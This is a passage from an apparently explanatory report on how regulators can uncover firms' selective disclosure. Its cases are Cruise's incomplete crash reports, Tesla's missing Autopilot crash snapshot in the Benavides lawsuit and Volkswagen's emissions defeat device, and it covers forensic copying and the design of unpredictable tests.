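Cruise later admitted that it had submitted a false written report to NHTSA, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a November 2024 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The company signed a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a charge while the firm meets set conditions. It accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors accepted that technical difficulties had interrupted the video. But a bad connection can't explain why the written narrative omitted the dragging, or why Cruise also left it out of the follow-up report ten days after the crash.

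### Doing the comparison on purpose

A regulator can make this kind of lucky exchange routine. The first step is to list everyone outside the firm who received an account of the event. The regulator can demand this list in its first information request, with the date of each contact and the names of those present. For Cruise, the list would have included the mayor's office, congressional staff and General Motors as well as the agencies. It should also include reporters, whose articles are public and dated, so a regulator can collect them without asking the firm.

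The regulator then needs to obtain each version. Letters and reports are easy to get. For a spoken briefing, the regulator should ask for the talking points, both sides' notes and the exact file that the firm played. Cruise's talking points for NHTSA included a prepared answer about why the car had moved after stopping, and after the meeting someone marked the answer "[Not discussed]". An official who received that document would have known immediately to ask about the movement.

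It also helps to ask for the file before the meeting ends. NHTSA sent Cruise an upload link one minute before its briefing ended and had the file that afternoon. The DMV waited a week to ask in writing and ended up in an argument about what its staff had seen.

Investigators then put all the versions on one timeline, along with when the firm learned each fact. This separates an honest early mistake from an omission. Cruise issued its first press statement at 12:53 a.m., nearly three hours before the engineer's message, and Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any employee other than the contractor at the scene knew about the dragging at that point. When Cruise's staff gave reporters much the same story that afternoon, the company had known about the dragging for hours.

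A timeline can also expose mistakes in the evidence. Quinn Emanuel gives two times for the mayor's office briefing, 9:05 and 10:05 a.m. The engineer who presented it was in the NHTSA preparation meeting that began at 9:05, so the later time is more likely.

To compare the versions, the investigator divides the event into small steps and marks in a grid which steps each account includes, because missing steps are much easier to see there than in a fluent narrative. For this crash, the steps would be the Nissan's impact, the taxi's impact, the first stop, the second movement and the final stop. Cruise's early accounts generally included the first three and then skipped to the Nissan driver's escape or the call to remote assistance.

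Vague or technical wording should count as a gap. In its written answer to the utilities commission on 19 October, Cruise said that the car had "attempted to achieve a minimal risk condition" by pulling out of the lane. A minimal risk condition is a safe state that a driverless car is supposed to reach when something goes wrong. Cruise did not write that a woman was underneath the car at the time, and the commission had to learn that from the accompanying video.

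Sometimes an agency can detect an omission from its own file alone. On 3 October the company gave NHTSA both a video that showed the dragging and a narrative that omitted it, and NHTSA had both by 2:37 p.m. The company's ten-day report repeated the narrative and declared that there were no updates, several days after Forbes had published the story. Anyone who compared the report with the video could have spotted the omission.

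Other differences may be innocent. On 16 October Cruise told the DMV that a remote operator was already connected when the car moved off with the woman underneath. In an internal message on 3 October, the chief operating officer had said the car moved before the operator connected. He may have been passing on an early misunderstanding. The investigator should still ask which account is right, because it affects whether a human could have intervened.

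The last step is to request the originals. The DMV made a good attempt in its letter of 10 October, which asked for all nine camera views, starting 60 seconds before the taxi touched the woman. Cruise first offered to show a video without handing it over. On 13 October it played a nine-minute version in two parts, with six camera views, and left out the lower front cameras that showed the dragging most clearly. Cruise staff had discussed "technical issues" that prevented a longer version of the nine-camera video.

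Officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video the same day. The video gave the DMV the fact it needed, but it was far less footage than the letter had demanded. An agency in this position should accept the short file as a partial response and keep the original request open.

### What gets in the way

Confidentiality rules can prevent agencies from exchanging documents. NHTSA had labelled its upload request to Cruise "CBI", which usually stands for confidential business information, and NHTSA can't share such information with states. If the video was protected, NHTSA could not forward it to the DMV, which may be why the DMV heard about the dragging in a conversation and then had to ask Cruise for the footage.

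A regulator can avoid this obstacle by asking the firm for a copy of whatever it gave the other agency. No official breaks a confidence, because the firm itself provides the copy. When the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, it said Cruise had to supply everything it had given NHTSA for the federal investigation before the DMV would consider reinstating the testing permit. If the DMV had made the same demand on 3 October, it could have had the full video that afternoon.

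A standing rule could make such copies automatic. Companies that run driverless passenger services in California must send the utilities commission every report that DMV regulations require, at the same time as they send it to the DMV. The rule did little good after this crash. Cruise had decided that the DMV's collision form, which includes a written narrative, did not apply to cars operating under its type of permit, so there was no narrative to copy to the commission. The rule also did not cover briefings.

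The commission nevertheless treated Cruise's incomplete briefing of the DMV as a breach of the rule. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) alleged that Cruise had misled the commission by misleading the DMV. The commission's own rules also forbid misleading it by omission, and it does not have to prove intent. A clearer rule would require a firm that briefs one regulator to send the briefing materials to the others.

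Separate briefings also make comparison harder in practice. Cruise gave four video briefings on 3 October, and the engineer was the only employee who attended all of them. The deputy general counsel joined the DMV briefing so that a second employee would have heard both it and NHTSA's. The two agencies made no such arrangement, although Reuters' *US agency, California gathering details of accident involving robot taxi and pedestrian* (2023) reported the same day that federal and state officials were both talking to Cruise. A joint call would have let the agencies agree on what they had seen, or one could at least have phoned the other that evening.

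Agencies that talk to each other can still fail to pass on important information. The DMV told the utilities commission on 11 October that it wanted a longer video, but Kong does not record anyone explaining what was missing. The commission had already requested footage from Cruise on 5 October and given it two weeks to respond, and Cruise answered on the last day. When commission staff asked on 18 October whether there was more relevant information, Cruise said a video was coming and did not mention the dragging.

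An agency and a firm may also remember the same briefing differently. Kong swore that Cruise had never offered to show the video during the call on 3 October. Cruise's representative said he had offered and she had declined, and two internal messages support him, one of them written on 10 October, before the dispute. There is no recording of the call, so neither account can be confirmed. A short email from the agency after each briefing, listing what the firm said and showed, would prevent most such disputes and let the firm correct any misunderstanding.

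The more serious limitation is that comparing accounts reveals nothing when a firm tells everyone the same incomplete story. Cruise told both reporters and the utilities commission that the car had stopped immediately, so an official who compared the two accounts would have found that they agreed and might have been reassured. Investigators therefore need at least one piece of evidence from outside the firm, such as a bystander's video or an emergency crew's photographs. NHTSA was poorly placed to receive such evidence from the public because, as internal emails obtained by 404 Media show, it had no good way to collect complaints about driverless cars.

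## Getting the raw data without relying on the firm

Raw data is the original record that a device makes, before anyone at the firm selects from it or summarises it. It can show what happened even when the firm's accounts of events all agree, but the regulator has to get it from somewhere the firm doesn't control.

### Where a second copy may be

The device is usually the best place to look. A modern car stores video and logs on board, and often keeps traces of them after sending them to the maker. The owner may also have dashcam clips, and in some places can use privacy law to demand whatever data the company holds. Such requests seem to have brought some of Tesla's late-reported crashes to light.

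The mobile network that connects the car won't have kept the video, but its records may show that the car sent a lot of data just after a crash. That would be evidence against a company's claim that it received none. A cloud provider may hold both the files and a log of who opened them, although US privacy law restricts what it can hand over without its customer's consent. A cloud copy also isn't fully independent of the firm, because the firm's employees can usually delete it. They can't easily delete data from a wrecked car in police storage, provided nobody reconnects the car to a network.

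### Recorders that the law regulates

Lawmakers have tried to guarantee a second copy by regulating recorders in cars. The oldest kind, the event data recorder, saves a few seconds of readings when the car detects a crash. It is usually in the air bag controller. US law does not require carmakers to install one, but nearly all do, and a federal rule called Part 563 specifies what it must store. The European Union has required one in all new cars since July 2024. Recorders for automated driving are newer.

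| Recorder | What it must store | Who can read it | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder | Speed, throttle and braking for five seconds before impact; severity of the crash; driver's seat belt and air bags | The owner; others with consent or a court order; NHTSA in an investigation | Video, location, whether driver assistance was on |
| EU event data recorder | Similar readings | National authorities, for accident research | Video, and anything that identifies the car or its owner |
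| Automated-driving recorder under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping | Times at which the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre | Authorities, subject to national law | What the sensors detected |
| California recorder for driverless cars in commercial use | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, kept for three years | Anyone with lawful access and a device that can download it | Everything after the collision |

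Part 563 requires carmakers to ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is on sale, so an investigator can buy the tool and read the data without contacting the company. In December 2024 NHTSA extended the pre-crash recording period to 20 seconds and increased the rate from two readings a second to ten, but gave carmakers years to comply.

These recorders were designed mainly for studying crashes, and they are a weak defence against selective disclosure. The California recorder was not required to capture the dragging in Cruise's 2023 crash, because it happened after the collision. A US event data recorder can show that a driver never braked, but not whether the car's cameras had detected the person in front of it. To find that out, investigators need the much larger files that carmakers collect for their own use and store in their own formats.

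### A crash in Key Largo

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how hard those files can be to get. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

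Within about three minutes, the car had packed its video, sensor readings and internal messages into a single file, which Tesla calls a collision snapshot, and uploaded it. Tesla's server acknowledged receipt. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car then "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking removes a file from the computer's directory but leaves the contents in place until other data overwrites them.

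Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena for the crash data. According to trial testimony quoted in Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, the lawyer told him to send a letter instead and dictated its contents. Riso thus let the company write its own information request. He received call logs and an owner's manual, among other things, but not the snapshot. Electrek concludes that the lawyer worded the letter to exclude the snapshot, though the article is openly hostile to Tesla.

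In June 2019 Riso took the car's media and Autopilot computers to a Tesla service centre for a meeting the lawyer had arranged. A technician who had never extracted data from an Autopilot computer plugged in the equipment and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had not powered up the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

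The plaintiffs asked for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found some video and logs but no snapshot, and told them and the court that it had produced everything it had. In August 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers got the two computers back from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for about five years. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what was there. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected strongly because a computer may install updates and overwrite unlinked files when it starts up.

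The two sides eventually agreed terms for a joint inspection on 30 October 2024. Tesla recovered some more log data from it, but still no snapshot. Working from a forensic copy in a Starbucks near Miami airport, greentheonly found the unlinked data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the upload. (Electrek puts the recovery in early 2025, but the court's chronology supports the earlier date.)

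The data was important to both sides' arguments. The plaintiffs used it to make a video that shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles an hour, those distances leave roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee. Tesla argued that the video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

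### Was it an honest mistake?

Tesla admits that the snapshot was on its servers from the beginning. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) sets out Tesla's explanation that its searches failed. Tesla normally indexes an incoming snapshot by the identity number of the Autopilot computer, then unpacks the files and indexes them again by a trip number. Staff searched for both numbers, found neither and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. Tesla's lawyer Joel Smith later described the company as "clumsy" and told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden evidence that helped it.

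The plaintiffs find this hard to believe. An Autopilot engineer's testimony indicated that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the copy in the central database. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer also claimed at trial that Tesla had used the snapshot in its own analysis of the crash, which would be very hard to reconcile with a failed search. But the data survived, and Electrek reports that Tesla eventually produced the original file intact, so any attempt to delete the data was not thorough.

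In April 2025, three months before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy data. She called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the data. She refused to enter judgment against Tesla automatically, partly because that requires very strong proof of bad faith and partly because the plaintiffs had the data in time for trial. They might not have had it if they hadn't obtained their own copy.

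A harsher ruling against Tesla appears to come from a different lawsuit, although Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* attributes it to this one. In that ruling, from October 2025, a judge applying Florida's state-court rules found that Tesla had shown wilful or deliberate disregard for orders to produce documents. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Tesla had handed over 123,000 pages four days before the hearing.

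### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in total. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

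The $243 million was awarded on claims about the car's design and Tesla's warnings, not as a fine for withholding data. But the missing snapshot probably affected how jurors saw the company. Tesla (2025) made that complaint in its motion for a new trial, arguing that the plaintiffs had spent hours on an irrelevant "coverup" story. It also said that the judge ruled the data dispute irrelevant to punitive damages only after the jury had heard it, then let the plaintiffs use it in closing arguments as a sign of guilt.

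Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a supporting brief asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supports Tesla, arguing in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the verdict would deter companies from adding safety features. The court appears not to have ruled yet. A win for Tesla would not undo the forensic finding, since Tesla accepts that it had the data.

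### What a regulator would have needed

Litigants, not a regulator, made this discovery five and a half years after the crash. It depended on a family that could keep a lawsuit going and that, by its own account, turned down a large settlement, which most crash victims will not do.

NHTSA has some of the legal power it would have needed. By statute, its officers may inspect a vehicle involved in a crash, impound it for up to 72 hours and copy a manufacturer's records. Three days is probably enough to copy a computer's memory if a laboratory is ready, but not if the agency must first negotiate with the manufacturer over how to do it, as the plaintiffs did. NHTSA would also have had to quickly choose this crash out of many.

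Expertise was scarcer than legal access. The Highway Patrol had lawful custody of the right computer for years, but nobody there knew that it held a deleted file and a receipt for the upload. A regulator would have needed an examiner who could copy a Tesla computer without starting it and who knew what Tesla's cars normally send after a crash. It could hire such examiners or keep a few independent specialists on contract. At almost no cost, it could also ask state police to call it before they take a car's computer to the maker.

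### Taking the copy

Investigators should secure the device before the firm handles it. They should photograph it, record its serial numbers and leave it switched off. If it has to stay on, they should put it in a container that blocks radio signals so that nobody can update or wipe it remotely. At the same time, they should order the firm to preserve its server copy and logs, because seizing a car doesn't protect data in a cloud account.

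From then on they need a chain of custody, a signed record of everyone who held the device, when, and what they did to it. Riso testified that he never let the computers out of his sight at the service centre, but he couldn't see what happened inside them, and the technician's account of that proved unreliable. If a company's technician has to touch the device, an independent examiner should be present and log every connection and command.

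The examiner then makes a forensic image, a bit-for-bit copy of the memory chip that includes the space marked as empty. Ordinary copying transfers only the files listed in the directory, so it would have missed the unlinked snapshot. All later work takes place on duplicates, and the original goes back into storage.

Next, the examiner calculates a hash of the image. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the whole file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the string. If the hash still matches a year later, nobody has altered the image since. A matching hash doesn't rule out changes to the device before the copying, which is why the custody record matters. Both sides should receive the hash immediately, so that neither can later accuse the other of editing the evidence.

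The examiner should read the image with tools the firm did not supply and have a second person repeat the work. The firm can offer its own interpretation, and it may well be right about what an obscure signal means. A regulator also needs an examiner who can explain the method publicly. In Miami, a forensic engineer, Alan Moore, presented the evidence instead of greentheonly, who stayed anonymous and did not testify.

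Finally, investigators compare the device's upload log with what the firm has told them. Moore found the snapshot's file name, hash and exact address on Tesla's server, so the plaintiffs could ask for that specific file. Reporting that an index search had failed was no longer an adequate response. Tesla's access logs showed that the file had been in storage since 6:16 p.m. Pacific time (9:16 p.m. in Florida), two minutes after the crash. Investigators have to convert time zones before treating a three-hour difference as suspicious.

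An upload receipt proves that a server received the file, but not that any employee knew about it or that the firm still has it. To test a firm's claim that it made an honest mistake, the regulator should also demand the search terms staff used, the systems they searched and the log of who opened or deleted the file.

### When the copy is hard to get or read

Proprietary formats are the most common obstacle. The plaintiffs complained that they couldn't search or use even the data Tesla did hand over, and greentheonly could read the rest only because he had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. An agency without someone who has that kind of experience may be unable to read even a perfect copy of the data.

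Encryption is a harder problem, because even skilled investigators may not be able to break it. Tesla has since tightened access to its crash data, and greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Carmakers have good reasons to encrypt, including preventing theft and protecting drivers' privacy. Lawmakers could extend the Part 563 approach to larger crash files, allowing carmakers to encrypt the data but requiring them to give authorised investigators a way to read it.

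Deletion can be routine, as it was in the Model S, or deliberate, as with the documents that Volkswagen employees destroyed. Either way, the chance of recovering the data falls each time the device runs. Crashes and fires also destroy hardware. A specialist can sometimes remove a memory chip from a broken circuit board and read it directly, but this may damage the chip, so both sides should agree on the method and watch the work. If the chip cannot be read, the firm's server may hold the only full copy, and the investigator must rely on the firm again. A network operator's record of the upload would at least show that there was data to request.

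## Testing the product under conditions the firm did not choose

Requests, comparisons and forensic copies all start from records that the firm or its machines made. If the product is on public sale, a regulator can also gather its own evidence by testing it, even when the firm has encrypted or deleted all its records. But the test has to differ from the one the firm expects. For about seven years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that did well in official emissions tests because their software recognised the tests.

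### How the cars recognised a test

A carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new model, and separate approval from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to sell it in California. Both agencies relied heavily on laboratory tests, in which the car runs on rollers (a dynamometer) while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The main US schedule lasts 31 minutes and covers about 11 miles. Publishing the schedule means every carmaker faces the same test, but it also lets an engineer program a car to recognise it.

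Volkswagen admitted programming diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests in a statement of facts attached to the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which it signed in January 2017. In 2006 its supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel engine that met strict new US limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and still attracted enough buyers. Their engineers borrowed an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and designed software that compared the car's movements with the official test schedules. If they matched, the emission controls worked fully. Otherwise the car ran in a "street mode" that cleaned the exhaust much less. Some engineers objected, but in November 2006 a supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught.

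In 2012 parts failed in some customers' cars, and Volkswagen engineers suspected that the software was keeping these cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. Two supervisors who heard this explanation told the engineers to destroy the document that illustrated it. The engineers then made the cars start in street mode and switch to test mode only when the software detected a test. They also added a check on the steering wheel, which stays still during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in older cars during maintenance and told regulators that the update was an improvement.

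This was selective disclosure as well as a rigged test. Volkswagen's staff described their emission controls to officials in detail but left out this one function. Carmakers must describe and justify every feature that changes how the emission controls work in response to speed, temperature or similar readings. A feature that weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted justification is a defeat device, and the EPA will not certify a car that has one.

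### Three cars in California

The study that exposed the cars began as an attempt to show European legislators that the cleaner diesels sold in the United States were feasible, according to *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga*, a set of slides by Thiruvengadam, one of the researchers. Researchers in Europe had found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the legal limit on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, was not trying to catch anyone when it paid West Virginia University about $69,000 to test some of the cars sold in the United States.

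For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues tested three cars, renting two from separate agencies and getting the third from a private owner. Their report did not name the models, but Thiruvengadam later identified them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The team put a portable gas analyser in each car and drove the cars on five routes in California, including a motorway, city streets and a mountain road. One route largely followed the Los Angeles streets on which engineers had based the official test. The team also drove the Passat to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 kilometres.

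CARB tested the Jetta and the Passat at its own laboratory in El Monte, so the researchers could compare the same cars on the official test and on the road.

| Car | How it removes nitrogen oxides | Emissions on the five routes | Emissions on the official test at CARB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Traps them in a catalyst | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Injects a urea solution | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
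| BMW X5 | Injects a urea solution | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

The statement of facts gives a higher figure, up to about 40 times the limit. This is compatible with the table, whose ranges seem to average the runs on each route. The Jetta's worst single run, in San Diego, produced 1.72 grams per kilometre, about 40 times the limit of roughly 0.043.

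The study showed a large discrepancy but not its cause, and several innocent explanations were possible. Urea systems work poorly when the exhaust is cool, as it often is in slow traffic. Hills make an engine work harder. The Jetta emitted between 19 and 97 per cent more on runs when its soot filter was cleaning itself. The equipment and the people on board made the cars about a tenth heavier than the weight used in the laboratory test.

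Thompson and colleagues had ruled out some explanations. They scanned the cars for fault codes and found none, used fuel from the same batch on the road and in the laboratory, and checked the portable analyser against CARB's instruments. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions. The remaining effects seemed too small to explain a factor of 35, especially since the BMW had met the limit on most of the same routes.

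But the BMW failed badly on the mountain road, and the Passat met the limit while cruising on flat motorway. Nobody could have told from these figures alone that one company had programmed its cars to recognise tests. Thiruvengadam has since stressed that his team did not find any defeat devices, and that data from three cars can't identify one. Testing more cars would have helped to rule out a fault in one car, but finding the same discrepancy in a hundred Jettas would not have revealed its cause. To find the cause, someone had to change the test or get an explanation from Volkswagen.

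### CARB's questions and Volkswagen's answers

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results around March 2014. In an internal email that Thiruvengadam quotes, Oliver Schmidt, who managed the company's environmental compliance in the United States, wrote, "It should first be decided whether we are honest". In April a task force briefed a supervisor on the per-car fines Volkswagen might face if regulators found the defeat device. Supervisors then chose to conceal the device while appearing to cooperate.

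CARB, in coordination with EPA, ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. On 1 October 2014, Volkswagen employees gave CARB several false reasons for the discrepancy, including driving patterns and technical issues. These explanations were hard to dismiss immediately because both factors do affect emissions. In December, Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall to update the cars' software.

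CARB kept the case open and began testing a repaired car in May 2015. It found that the recall had reduced emissions on the road somewhat but that they were still much too high, as it later told Volkswagen in a letter of 18 September. CARB's engineers then wrote a new laboratory cycle that repeated one part of the official test over and over, and emissions rose as the cycle went on. This was better evidence than another road test because hills, traffic and weather could not have caused the rise in a laboratory.

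The agencies also threatened to withhold the approval Volkswagen needed for its 2016 models. The threat led senior staff to ask for a briefing, which they received on 27 July. On 5 August two employees met a CARB official in Michigan and again failed to mention the defeat device. On 18 August supervisors approved a script for a meeting with CARB the next day. The script called for employees to keep concealing the device so that the 2016 cars would be approved.

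At that meeting, in El Monte, one employee disregarded the script and explained that some of the cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers than on the road. On 3 September a supervisor formally admitted that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device, but pretended not to have known about it before. EPA made the violation public on 18 September. The allegations covered roughly 482,000 cars, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

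*VW's US CEO to face tough questions in congressional hearing* (Associated Press, 2015) reported that Volkswagen confessed only when the agencies refused to approve its 2016 cars. The threat to sales was probably necessary, since Volkswagen had kept up its false explanations for more than a year while it could still sell cars. It was not quite sufficient, because supervisors responded with another plan to mislead CARB. They might have held out longer if everyone had followed that plan, but CARB had already found in its tests that the recall did not solve the problem, and Volkswagen was running out of plausible explanations.

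### The deleted documents

The two weeks between the employee's disclosure and the formal admission gave others time to destroy evidence. On 26 August Volkswagen's American lawyers sent its headquarters in Germany the text of a notice ordering staff to preserve documents. An in-house lawyer there told engineers that the notice was coming and that they should check their documents. Several took this as advice to delete them. The notice went out in Germany on 1 September.

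About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents. At least two also asked people at an outside engineering company to delete theirs. Volkswagen owned half of that company and was its largest customer, which made it unlikely to be a useful second source for investigators. One supervisor obtained a hard drive containing supervisors' emails and later asked an assistant to throw it away. Volkswagen eventually recovered many of the deleted files and reported the destruction to prosecutors itself.

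Volkswagen issued its notice to preserve records after employees knew that a confession was likely, and more than a year after CARB learned of the discrepancy. A regulator should order a firm to preserve its records as soon as it finds an unexplained discrepancy, even though the cause may be innocent. Deleting records could have hidden who approved Volkswagen's software, but anyone with one of the cars and an analyser could still measure what it emitted.

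### Audi's assurance about the larger engines

Volkswagen's 3.0-litre diesels come close to a natural experiment. In the same year, the same regulator first asked the same group of companies for an assurance and later tested the cars.

Audi had developed these engines for large Audis, the Volkswagen Touareg and the Porsche Cayenne. The engines cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution, and the software injected less of it in normal driving than during a test. The cars could therefore go further between services and have a smaller urea tank, which left more room for luggage.

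On 27 January 2015 CARB told Volkswagen that it would not approve the 2016 versions until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem as the smaller engines. Audi employees gave that confirmation in a presentation on 24 March. It was false, but CARB approved the cars the next day. CARB had withheld approval, as it had in the 2.0-litre case, but this time Audi could meet its condition simply by making a statement.

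After Volkswagen admitted cheating with the smaller engines, both agencies wrote to carmakers on 25 September to announce extra tests. Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, told them to expect tests under driving conditions that a car might reasonably meet in normal use, but gave no speeds, routes or timings. Daly and Krisher (2015) reported that EPA was adding on-road tests, though the letter's wording would also allow a new laboratory test cycle.

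The California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested a 2016 Audi A6 and a 2014 Touareg on new screening cycles. EPA tested another 2014 Touareg, and Environment Canada tested a 2015 Porsche Cayenne. By 2 November all three agencies had evidence of a defeat device, according to CARB's *Defeat Device Screening Volkswagen Group of America, Inc* (2015). EPA alleged that emissions reached nine times the limit (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

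So the agencies had announced that tests were coming and kept only the details secret. The announcement did little harm because the software was already in customers' cars. The Touareg also failed one of the standard certification tests. If CARB had run that test on a Touareg in March instead of accepting Audi's word, it might have had reason to withhold approval.

Volkswagen publicly denied the allegation on 2 November. On 19 November Audi admitted to three undisclosed features and, when EPA pressed, conceded that one was a defeat device. According to the California Air Resources Board's *Statement from CARB on defeat devices on 3-liter VW, Audi diesel engines*, the companies also told the agencies that the problem affected every 3.0-litre diesel from model years 2009 to 2016, a much larger group than the agencies had tested. Audi took another eight months to describe the software fully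 enough to concede that parts of two features met the definition of a defeat device. It disclosed further elements of the software in May 2016 and made that concession in July.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of testing over asking. By the autumn CARB knew that Volkswagen had lied about the smaller engines, so it had good reason to examine the larger ones closely, and two other agencies were helping. In March it had only a suspicion. But it already knew from the Jetta and the Passat that a car could pass the official test and pollute heavily on the road, and it could have rented an Audi to test. Asking Audi was still worthwhile, because the company replied with a false statement, where before it had only omitted information.

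### Reading the cars' code

Investigators can sometimes read a car's software as well as test its emissions. A team from UC San Diego and Ruhr University, with the independent researcher Felix Domke, spent a year analysing the software in Volkswagen's engine computers. They did not need the company's cooperation because they got copies from its maintenance website and from car enthusiasts' forums, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* (2017).

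They examined about 900 versions of the software and found the mechanism in roughly 400. The code checked for signs of a test, such as distance covered, speed and steering wheel position, and could hold up to ten test profiles. The function was labelled "acoustic condition", as if it controlled engine noise. A Volkswagen engineer had used a similar name in a May 2006 email, warning colleagues that Audi's "acoustic function" was pure cheating on the test and that they could not use it in that form in the United States.

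The researchers also reported a simpler trick in the Fiat 500X. Its emission controls ran fully for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. The European laboratory test at the time lasted just under 20 minutes, so it would have ended before the controls changed. An examiner could expose a timer like this by measuring emissions during an hour's drive, without reading any code.

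Code has advantages as evidence. It can reveal the trigger, which emissions data can only suggest, and one file may describe thousands of cars. Volkswagen would also have struggled to keep blaming driving patterns if CARB could have pointed to the function that compared the car's speed with the official schedule.

But the researchers began after Volkswagen had confessed, so they knew roughly what to look for. A regulator would have had to find an unknown function with a misleading name among many legitimate ones that also respond to speed and temperature. Finding a function also does not prove that it is active. Bosch made the engine computers for both Volkswagen and Fiat, but the carmakers entered the settings that enabled the code, so an examiner needs both the program and the settings from a car on the road. Road tests can help by showing the conditions under which emissions jump, which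 the examiner can then look for in the code.

### Designing a test that a firm can't prepare for

An agency should start by getting its own sample. The West Virginia team rented ordinary cars that Volkswagen had no chance to prepare. EPA can also require carmakers to supply production cars for testing, as Bunker reminded them, but a carmaker that knows which car is going to the laboratory can inspect it or update its software first. Buying or renting anonymously avoids this, but the agency then doesn't know how previous drivers treated the car, so it has to check for faults, unusual fuel and modifications, as Thompson and colleagues did.

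Testing may not require many cars of the same model. Mechanical defects vary from car to car, but cars with the same software version and settings should detect a test in the same way. If a second car of the same model shows a similar discrepancy, a fault in the first car probably doesn't explain it. The money is then better spent on testing other models or older software versions.

The agency then runs the official test to get a baseline and changes the conditions a little at a time. It might put the segments of the test in a different order, repeat one of them or keep driving after the scheduled end. An engine doing nearly the same work at nearly the same temperature should produce similar emissions. If they jump tenfold, the cause is probably the software, and the change that set off the jump is a clue to what the software was detecting. The agency should repeat the baseline at the end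 to check that the car hasn't developed a fault.

A road test covers conditions that nobody thought to include in the laboratory, but it changes many variables at once, so it is better at finding a discrepancy than explaining one. CARB sensibly went from road tests back to laboratory tests once it knew there was a discrepancy to explain. West Virginia University's researchers later combined real-world and laboratory tests in a study of five Fiat Chrysler vehicles, according to WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017).

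The agency should keep the altered cycles secret, at least until it has used them. If it published ten new cycles, an engineer could add ten new profiles to the software. It is better to draw speeds and durations at random within realistic limits, so that even the agency's staff can't leak the next test far in advance. By 2013 European officials were considering randomly generated laboratory cycles alongside road tests.

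Carmakers can reasonably object that they can't design a car to pass a test they have never seen. Regulators can address this by using the secret test for screening, not to decide whether a car passes. A bad result then obliges the firm to explain itself. US law suits this approach because an undisclosed defeat device is itself a violation, so the agency doesn't have to set a numerical limit for every possible drive.

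Finally, the agency can withhold approval until it understands the discrepancy, but this works only if it insists on an explanation it can test. If the firm blames cold weather, the agency should repeat the drive on a warm day. If the firm offers a software update, the agency should install it and measure again before closing the case. CARB tested the 2014 recall in this way but did not test Audi's assurance.

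A regulator can use approval as leverage only over products that still need it. Volkswagen's existing cars remained legal to drive and kept polluting while CARB investigated. Withholding approval is also hard on an honest firm, which loses sales until it can explain a gap that it may not understand itself. The agency owes such a firm the test data and a quick retest, though it can withhold the details of how it will run the next test.

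### The costs

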